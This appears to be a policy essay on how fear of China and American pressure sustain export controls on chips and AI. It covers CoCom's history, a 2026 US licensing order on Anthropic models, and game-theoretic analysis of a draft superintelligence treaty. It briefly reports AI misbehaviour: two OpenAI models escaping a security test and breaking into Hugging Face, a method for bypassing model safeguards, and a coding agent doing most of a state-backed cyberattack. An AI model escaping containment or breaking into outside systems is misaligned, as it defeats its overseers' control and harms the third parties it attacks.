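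How threatening a state looks depends on its power, its proximity, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. In an interview in Fletcher Security Review's *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), Walt used this to explain the Cold War. The United States was stronger but far from Europe and Asia, while the Soviet Union was close and had an army built for conquest, so rich countries such as West Germany and Japan sided with the United States. Walt thinks China's neighbours are now balancing against it for similar reasons, because of its behaviour under Xi Jinping as well as its growing strength.

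Walt's theory predicts that Japan will enforce chip controls more willingly than the Netherlands, which is much further from China. It also predicts that allies will tighten their controls when China alarms them and relax them when relations improve. Walt concluded that foreign aid rarely gives a donor much leverage over its allies, which suggests that they would keep enforcing even if the United States stopped asking them to.

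The theory explains alliances better than trade. A frightened government can buy weapons and host American troops while still letting its companies sell to the country it fears, since one more sale may seem to add little to the danger. Distance may also matter less for AI than for armies, because a government does not have to be China's neighbour to worry about attacks carried out with AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used an Anthropic coding agent to attack about 30 organisations in 2025, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

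### CoCom and the Soviet threat

The closest precedent for today's chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. From January 1950, the United States and its allies used it to agree on which goods and technologies to withhold from communist states. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone, and its decisions had to be unanimous. It still lasted 44 years and grew to 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO.

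The length of CoCom's embargo list roughly measures how much its members were willing to restrict. The figures come from the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979).

| Date | Items under embargo | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | Members were setting up CoCom |
| January 1952 | 285 | The Korean War |
| August 1954 | 170 | A year after the Korean armistice |
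| July 1958 | 118 | A year after Britain relaxed its rules for China |
| March 1976 | 149 | Détente between the superpowers |

The numbers are estimates, and one item can cover a single machine or a whole class of them. But the list more than tripled around the start of the Korean War and shrank by 40 per cent soon after it ended, as Walt's theory would predict. European governments that wanted more trade had also been pressing for cuts.

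American aid helped start CoCom. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe. The United States later threatened, in the Battle Act, to cut off aid to any country that exported forbidden goods to communist states, but it never did. When allies wanted to sell forbidden goods, the United States often agreed to an exception in CoCom, which gave the president grounds to continue their aid.

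By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid. By 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment considered the economic leverage this aid had given the United States gone, yet European and Japanese governments still found CoCom useful. This is the best evidence that fear of the Soviet Union mattered in its own right, since CoCom outlasted the aid by decades. It isn't conclusive, because these countries also depended on American troops for their defence and so had reason to keep the United States happy.

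CoCom survived, but its members did not enforce it strictly. The value of exceptions they approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. The United States was known as the strictest member, but it requested about half of the exceptions, partly because American companies led the world in computers. The exceptions grew as relations with the Soviet Union improved, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* traces a wider loosening of Western controls to President Nixon's pursuit of détente.

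The controls may still have been worthwhile. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) cites a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The paper finds their effect hard to separate from that of the Soviet economy, which was bad at using the technology it did obtain.

### Britain's break over China in 1957

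During the Korean War, CoCom's members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet bloc. The extra restrictions, known as the China differential, stayed in place after the war. The United States had its own total embargo on China and wanted its allies to remain as strict as possible.

The allies were less worried about China and more interested in its market. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) reported that pressure for change had grown since 1954, mostly from Britain, Japan, France and West Germany, and that much of it came from commercial interests. These governments also saw no reason in principle to treat China differently from the Soviet Union. China also tried to make Japan drop the controls by refusing to sell it coal and iron ore, much as it later withheld rare earths from the United States.

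In November 1955 U.S. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked Harold Macmillan, then the British foreign secretary, to wait because he wanted to use the controls as a "bargaining counter" with China, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*. Macmillan said he would try, although Britain's trade ministry would object. Dulles asked again in December, and Britain put off any decision until the two governments had met in Washington.

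Members then relied more on exceptions. In 1956 they approved $79 million of exports to China that the rules would otherwise have prohibited, equal to about two-fifths of China's recorded imports from member countries. For most of these exceptions, members only had to notify the others afterwards. The State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions* warned that uncertainty about members' policies may have weakened the whole system.

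In May 1957 France proposed phasing out the differential within a year, and the United States offered to lift controls on many goods if members tightened them on the rest. Most members, including the United States, then accepted a compromise, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would apply the same lists to China as to the Soviet bloc, and that he expected most other members to follow (Hansard, 1957). The differential was gone by the end of the year.

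Britain suffered few consequences for its decision. Two weeks later, Macmillan wrote in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* that the disagreement did not seem to have caused much trouble in Congress or the press. Eisenhower had already said in public that he saw little advantage in the differential. American requests had probably delayed Britain's decision by about 18 months, but they had not prevented it.

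Britain did not stand to gain much either by dropping the differential, the extra controls on exports to China. Even after a later round of cuts to the embargo list, Time's *Cutting the List* put communist countries' share of British exports at 2.6 per cent. But keeping the differential also prevented little harm, since China could already get most of the restricted goods through other countries. Britain was afraid enough to keep the controls that applied to both China and the Soviet bloc, but it had needed American persuasion to keep the extra ones, and it dropped those first.

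### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sales and the end of CoCom

A company can break the rules even when its government takes the threat seriously. Between 1981 and 1984 the Toshiba Machine Company, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics firm, supplied a Soviet shipyard with eight computer-controlled milling machines for about $28 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers and software. CoCom prohibited the export of machines that could cut along three or more axes at once. The companies told their governments that the machines could cut along only two axes, but four could cut along nine and the others along five, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

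The Soviet navy used the machines to make quieter propellers, so its submarines became harder to track. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Nobody can verify these figures, but even the lowest is more than 35 times what the Soviet buyers paid. The sellers made money from a deal that endangered the whole alliance, including Japan and Norway.

When the sales became public in 1987, nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, as Bown (2023) describes, and lawmakers called for bans on imports from both companies. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Almost three years later, the National Academies found Japan committed to much stricter enforcement than before. This improvement owed more to American pressure than to fear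 of the Soviet Union. The Soviet threat had not suddenly grown in 1987, but the American reaction had given Japan more to lose from lax enforcement.

Members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States was by then more powerful than ever, so a lack of American power can't explain the timing. This fits Walt's theory well, although the United States had also lost its own reason to press for the controls. The replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia, names no target and does not oblige its members to restrict anything.

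Shared fear therefore seems to have kept a basic set of restrictions going for four decades. American pressure seems to have led members to sign up at the start, kept them stricter than they wanted to be for a while, and made them take violations more seriously.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making machines

The Netherlands and Japan matter to today's controls because Chinese chipmakers need their machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, when American officials lobbied against a planned sale. After the United States introduced its chip controls in October 2022, it persuaded both countries to restrict more types of equipment. Japan's new rules took effect in July 2023. The Dutch rules, which covered some of ASML's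 less advanced machines, took effect that September. Both governments cited security, and neither named China as the target.

The controls have cost these companies less than one might expect. *Toshiba's Big Technology Export Scandal* quotes a complaint from ASML's side that EUV machines make up half of its turnover, but that is their share of worldwide sales, and ASML can still sell them to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Its sales to China rose after the 2023 rules because Chinese chipmakers bought many of the older machines they could still get. ASML can't sell China its best products, but like Nvidia it has had plenty of other business. Dutch enforcement is therefore only weak evidence of strong fear, since it has not yet required much sacrifice.

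A second problem raised in the same complaint is that a Chinese chipmaker without the best lithography machines has to buy more etching and deposition equipment, mainly from American companies. A government may accept losses that its allies share, but it will have more trouble explaining to a domestic company why an ally's companies are profiting from the restrictions.

The MATCH Act reflects American lawmakers' view that the Netherlands and Japan have not done enough to restrict exports to Chinese chipmakers. The Associated Press reported in November that senators wanted to "compel" the two countries to match American restrictions. That lawmakers see a need for compulsion suggests the two governments are less worried than Congress.

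Lind and Mastanduno expect such pressure to cause trouble. They argue that the United States has more at stake in the strategic contest with China, while its partners in Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade. Their agreement is therefore narrow, and will hold only if the United States keeps the list of restricted goods short and avoids punishing its friends. They doubt that it can, because American politicians compete to look tough on China. CoCom's history supports them. If Dutch and Japanese fear is enough to keep EUV machines out of China but not to justify the rest of the American list, the other restrictions would be in the same position as the China differential.

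Their argument partly conflicts with Walt's. He would expect Japan, which is close to China, to feel more threatened than the United States. Both could be right if Japan fears China's armed forces but doubts that withholding another type of chip-making machine would weaken them much.

### Why fear and alliance politics are hard to separate

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) attributes the participation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to shared concern about Chinese capabilities and to the politics of partnership with the United States. It would be useful to know how much each contributes, because they would change differently over time. Concern about China might grow as AI improves. Participation that depends on American pressure could end if the United States loses interest or decides to trade away its controls.

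In practice, the two causes overlap. Fear of China makes a government value American protection more, so it has more reason to accept American requests, including ones it thinks are pointless. When Japan restricts exports because it wants American help in a war over Taiwan, it is giving in to alliance politics out of fear. The same events also strengthen both causes. If China announced a major advance in military AI, Japan would become more worried and American officials would press it harder.

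Official explanations are weak evidence of a government's motives. A government that has given in to American pressure will usually prefer to tell its voters that it acted for its own security. It may also tell Chinese officials that it had no choice, hoping to avoid retaliation.

The clearest test would be for the United States to relax a control that its allies could keep. The American waivers for Russian oil came close to this in 2026, and Britain and the European Union did not copy them. That fits Walt's theory, since Russia is near both and at war with one of their neighbours. Chip-making machines have had no similar test, because the United States still wants its allies to withhold them, even though it has allowed sales of some better AI chips to China. If it stopped asking, Japan might well keep its rules. The Netherlands seems more likely to relax its own, because it is further from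 China and has one very large company that wants to sell there.

### Cheap Chinese models in American companies

Fear of Chinese AI has evidently not stopped many American companies from using it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American firms were adopting Chinese open-weight (freely downloadable) models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record's article on their findings, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The chairs called this use of Chinese models a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work.

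This is not defection, because the chip controls restrict what companies sell to China, not what they download from it. Nor does it show that these companies consider China harmless. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to send its data to China and may pay the Chinese developer nothing. It keeps all the savings from using a cheaper model, while any harm from helping Chinese AI spread would fall on the whole country. American companies can therefore act as if there were no threat, even though their government treats the same technology as one of its main security problems.

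Chinese AI appeals more to countries that see China as a trading partner. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), a former Commerce Department official compares China's approach to the one that spread Huawei's telecoms equipment, because Chinese companies often supply the model along with cheap or free supporting infrastructure. A government whose hospitals and ministries run on Chinese AI would probably find it harder to join a coalition against China.

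Good open-weight models also reduce the harm a country can prevent by withholding its own. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026 British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best American models. The American models were still clearly more dangerous, but an attacker without access to them had a usable alternative.

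### When the United States cut off its allies

In June 2026 fear of China led the American government to withhold AI from its allies. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, which *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) called the most powerful model in the world. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a more specialised model with strong hacking abilities.

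The order covered every country, foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to the chips used to train it.

The government seems to have acted because of a method for bypassing the models' safeguards. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon had reportedly told the administration about the method, and the White House became concerned that China could gain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public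 models could also find. Anthropic was losing business and had reason to play the problem down, but the government published no evidence to the contrary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

The order's scope did not match its stated purpose. One of its two legal grounds was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

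On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5. The partners Anthropic described were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Allied governments and companies had to wait until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them (dates from Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Foreign users got Fable 5 back on 1 July with stricter safeguards.

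French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal in the French centre and Geert Wilders on the Dutch far right called for AI sovereignty, meaning AI that a country controls itself. One commentator contrasted Canadians' loss of access to American models with the loopholes through which American chips could still reach China.

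Governments responded less dramatically. In the same month, 35 countries signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a group of allies around AI and chip supply chains. None of the reported reactions involved loosening controls on China. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios it was "too early to tell" how the order would affect the spread of American technology.

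### How strategic value can divide a coalition

Walt's theory helps explain why an 18-day order could still matter after it ended. States judge threats partly by other states' intentions, and the order gave allies a reason to wonder about American intentions. Allies are very unlikely to start treating the United States as an enemy, but they may want protection against being cut off again.

Satellite navigation shows how this can happen among allies. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after that it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, while Russia and China also developed theirs, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe stayed in NATO throughout, so hedging against an ally does not have to end the alliance,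 though it does reduce the ally's leverage.

Few countries can afford to develop frontier AI, so most would have to hedge with open-weight models, often Chinese ones. A former adviser to the US commerce secretary told Axios that he expected much of the world to move towards them, at least slightly. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a similar prediction. Neither forecast includes figures on what countries have adopted since June. Relying on Chinese models is also risky, because China could stop its companies from releasing new ones, although it could not take back copies people had already downloaded.

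An unreliable supplier also gives its allies less reason to enforce. Suppose enforcement costs an ally 6 a year, 5 in lost sales and 1 in policing, but averts harm worth only 4 to it. The ally would rather quit. If quitting would also mean losing access to American AI worth 3 a year, enforcement becomes worthwhile because its total benefit rises to 7. But if the ally thinks it has an even chance of losing that access whatever it does, enforcing preserves only 1.5 of that value on average, and the total benefit falls to 5.5. The ally then quits, even though it fears the rival as much as before.

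Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement relies on this kind of reward. Only countries that met international safety standards could buy the most advanced chips. He expects countries to join partly because they share a concern about dangerous AI and partly to keep their chip supply. The second motive depends on the supplying countries honoring the agreement during a scare.

They would find that hardest with the most capable models. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they tighten their controls. A larger lead would make American models more valuable to allies, and the American government would have a strong reason to keep enforcing so as to stay ahead. It would also have more reason to keep the best American models at home, since every foreign user is another possible route to China.

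## Agreements that include the rival

If China joined an agreement to limit frontier AI, the United States and China would each worry that the other was still developing it in secret. That fear could give either government a reason to leave, because one that suspected cheating might feel safer if it resumed its own work. CoCom's members, by contrast, feared a rival outside the agreement, which gave them a reason to keep enforcing it.

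Fear of AI itself has the opposite effect. If officials in both countries believed that an advanced model could escape human control, neither government would want anyone to build one, including its own companies.

A government can fear both losing control of AI and a rival building it, and what it does may depend on what it expects of the rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example involving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Suppose the United States could build it and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it considers just as disastrous. The United States will go ahead, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, the same government would do better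 to hold back, even though its opinion of AI had not changed.

### How the draft agreement would work

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence soon. Any state could join, but the United States and China would be in charge. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would set policy and appoint a Director-General to four-year terms. The Director-General would run a technical body that tracks chips, checks how their owners use them and proposes changes to the limits. The Council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

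The draft aims for worldwide membership because a pause by one or two countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but no other country did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training runs up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
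| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, on site |
| Training runs above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ | Banned |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Owners must move them to monitored sites within 120 days |
| Research on more efficient training or better AI chips | Restricted or banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

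The research ban would be harder to police than the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, which makes these measures at least conceivable. But they concede that a few people working on ordinary computers could escape notice.

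A member that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would therefore rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies, which would also receive everything the technical body learned. Fear of the rival would help by giving both countries a reason to look hard for cheating.

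The same difficulty affects punishment. A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. It could do this to a smaller state, but not to the United States or China without that country's consent. Against those two, the remaining option is a clause that lets any member take protective action by itself, as a last resort, on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The other members promise not to retaliate, but it is hard to imagine either nuclear power keeping that promise after an attack on its soil.

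Rivals might also deter each other without a treaty. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world where countries hold back because they expect others to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This works only as long as each country can see and reach the others' projects, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain open to protective action afterwards. A departing superpower might ignore these severe terms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Among other measures, they suggest that the United States and China install switches that let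 each permanently shut down the other's clusters. A departing country would then lose its chips even if it refused to cooperate.

Because of the vetoes, a government under pressure from its AI companies could not raise the training limit alone, but it could block a reduction. The Director-General could make urgent cuts immediately, but they would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved them.

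### Is the race a trust dilemma?

Drezner compared enforcing sanctions to a prisoner's dilemma, but Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each country would prefer to hold back if it could count on the other to do the same, but would rather race than hold back alone.

The argument starts from two assumptions behind calls for the United States to race: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. If so, a country that was losing the race might attack its rival's data centres before the rival could finish. Winning would also be dangerous, because the winner might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat the world's armies. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to overthrow their own government.

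A simple game shows how much trust restraint requires. The table gives invented scores for the United States, and China's are the mirror image.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the United States assigns to China holding back. Restraint is worth 4p on average to the United States, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, so the United States needs to think China is more than two-thirds likely to hold back.

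Now suppose that racing also brings a commercial gain, c, whatever China does. Restraint is then better only when

p > (2 + c) / 3.

| Commercial gain from racing | Score for racing alone | Score if both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 83% |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 92% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | No level is enough |

At a gain of 1, a country certain that its rival would hold back would be indifferent between racing and restraint. Above 1, it would race. The trust dilemma would then have become a prisoner's dilemma, even though AI was no more or less dangerous than before. Between 1 and 2, both countries would still prefer joint restraint to a race, but neither would choose restraint. If the gain doubled every year from 0.25, it would pass 1 after two years. Members could then abandon an agreement while they still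 thought it worth having, unlike in the earlier calculation, where the agreement failed because its costs and benefits slowly crossed.

The gain from racing has to grow in only one country for both to race. If American companies stood to gain 1.5 from racing and Chinese companies nothing, the United States would race. China would expect this and race too, since it would score 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China might also race if it merely overestimated what American companies had to gain.

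Fear also changes the threshold. If officials become more afraid of being left behind, so that holding back while the other races scores −3 instead of 0, the confidence they need in their rival rises from two-thirds to five-sixths with no commercial gain. A commercial gain of 0.5 alone has the same effect. If they instead become more afraid of AI, so that racing scores one point less whatever the rival does, the threshold falls to one-third. More capable models could cause all three changes at once. With both fears and a commercial gain of 0.5, the threshold would be three-quarters, slightly above the original two-thirds.

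Penalties can offset some of the commercial gain. If racing brought an extra 1.5 but also a 50% chance of a penalty worth 2, the average gain would fall to 0.5 and restraint would again be possible. Under the draft agreement, a penalty on the United States or China would have to come mainly from the other country, since the Council could not agree to impose one.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that racing is so dangerous that an agreement could work even with far from perfect inspections, and that the prospect of conflict might be enough to deter cheating. Their model leaves out commercial profit because it assumes that states act above all to survive. It also depends on leaders believing that racing is dangerous. A president who was confident that American engineers could control superintelligence might score racing alone at 5, and no assurance about China would then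 make restraint attractive.

The two researchers also answer a common objection, that inspectors who see enough to catch cheating will also see military secrets. They agree that this problem would probably defeat arms control for AI in general, because the same models have military and civilian uses. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to inspect, since it would need enormous data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. But the companies most likely to build superintelligence train their commercial models in similar data centres with similar methods. As those models become more valuable, it may get harder to separate a forbidden project from an ordinary product.

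Past treaties are only a limited guide to these arguments. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, citing Russian violations. Rivals can evidently restrain themselves together for decades, and suspicion of cheating can end the arrangement. But such missiles have no civilian customers. No treaty has yet required two rivals to give up their most valuable commercial technology, so theory alone supports the claim that profit would turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, and the opposing claim that fear of AI would prevent this.

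### What the first defector gains

In the game above, both countries decide at the same moment whether to race. In practice, one would cheat first and the other would respond when it found out. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that an agreement's stability depends on how much of a lead the first country to cheat can build before the other responds.

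They give continued cooperation a value of 1 and winning the race a value of W. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both sides. If d is the chance of such a catastrophe and q is the first defector's chance of winning the race if there is none, cheating is a bad bet as long as

W × (1 − d) × q < 1.

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. A country would then cheat only if it thought moving first would give it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. The next table extends the calculation to higher values of winning.

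| Value of winning | Chance of winning needed if catastrophe risk is 10% | If catastrophe risk is one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 56% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 44% | 60% |
| 3 | 37% | 50% |

If two rivals were equal and one defected, it would have about a 50 per cent chance of winning even if the other side caught it at once. At a catastrophe risk of 10 per cent, even perfect detection would therefore not protect the agreement once winning was worth more than about 2.2 times as much as cooperating. Commercial value could raise W to that point, just as it could raise c above 1 in the simpler game.

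Below that point, faster detection matters. If inspectors noticed a secret training run within days, the other country could start its own before it fell far behind. But if the run stayed hidden for a year, the defector might already have a model that sped up its later research.

Aarne and Petrie propose to shorten the delay by attaching a security processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing without revealing everything else in the data centre. Rivals could design the processor together, or each could supply its own, with the chip locking if the two gave conflicting results. Random tests would help expose sabotage at the factory. If saboteurs altered 1,000 processors and inspectors tested one in every thousand overall, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one altered processor.

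The processor could also refuse to run forbidden work instead of only reporting it, but this might be less stable, according to the report. A country that secretly bypassed the lock would have unrestricted chips while its rival's were still locked, giving it a better chance of winning. If the processors only reported violations, the rival could respond immediately, but both countries would then have huge numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race, and the agreement might collapse very quickly.

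Even reliable reporting would miss chips that nobody had declared. A government could hide chips and claim to have lost them, and the uncertainty over Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips shows how plausible that claim might sound. Making chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working would solve much of this problem, but not for the millions of chips already in use.

The same condition applies when a country decides whether to join. A leader that gave itself an 80 per cent chance of winning, and valued winning at 1.5, would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. The other side could offer concessions to make cooperation worth more to the leader, but these would have to increase if the leader's advantage grew. The weaker country therefore has a reason to settle early, and the stronger one has a reason to wait.

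Almost all of these numbers are assumptions. The 10 per cent risk has some empirical basis in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised the figure because the survey did not ask respondents to imagine an uncontrolled race. Nobody has measured how much governments value winning, or how large a lead a secret project could gain. The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction, although most governments would surely rather lose. If the model rated losing above extinction, cheating would be more tempting than the table shows.

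### Do the two governments fear AI itself?

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might threaten human survival. Its essay, 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), argues that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that no country can manage such risks alone. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the warning 11 days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

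According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The blogger cautions that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and notes that it does not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for an intelligence explosion more loosely, to mean something like a burst of progress.

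The essay was one of several warnings. In July two OpenAI models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of material about the test. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, 钟言's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), described a growing view that loss of control was a real risk. It blamed the American government for paying too little attention to safety and insisted that stopping AI development was not the answer. In September The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic.

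American official statements are less consistent. On 22 September President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026). *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in. He also wanted official documents to call it "super intelligence", which Walker (2026) described as a rebrand in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*.

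Two months later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs points out that China's account of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

Trump's two statements don't necessarily contradict each other. He may dislike a scheme run by the United Nations but accept a bargain with Xi, and the draft agreement's two-member Council is closer to such a bargain. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with a joint declaration by the two leaders on responsible AI and adding inspections and limits later. An understanding about military decisions could be such a first step. But it would cost AI companies almost nothing, so it would be weak evidence that either government would accept a limit on training.

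Some prominent Americans in the industry are more alarmed than their government. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for international cooperation to pace frontier development. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports both warnings, but Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. An official who agreed with Franzen would have good reason to fear a rival's AI, but much less reason to give up American AI in exchange for Chinese restraint.

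Measures against a rival can also make a joint agreement harder to reach. The *Qiushi* essay says, without naming the United States, that repeated unilateral export controls have reduced trust between the great powers and hindered cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. This claim serves China's interest in getting more chips, but the game suggests it could still be right, because a country that expects its rival to seek an advantage at every opportunity will be less confident of the rival's restraint. The United States issued its rule on remote access on 16 November, the day the essay appeared online and three days before the two leaders met.

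*Qiushi* proposes remedies far more modest than its warning. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), another extract on the journal's website, recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. It calls for AI to remain under human control, but it also defends each country's right to choose its own form of regulation. That right would be hard to reconcile with giving American inspectors a veto over Chinese training runs.

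Chinese companies are openly pursuing AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The draft agreement would restrict or ban much of this research.

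## How few suppliers and a self-reliant buyer change the incentives

Today's chip controls and any future agreement with China both depend on governments knowing who has advanced chips. Two features of the chip trade have no counterpart in oil. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and China, the main target of the controls, has been rejecting chips that the United States would let it buy.

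### A trade with few suppliers

Advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands and Japan. They also contain high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung dominate the market for this memory, according to InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. The American company Micron is the other large supplier.

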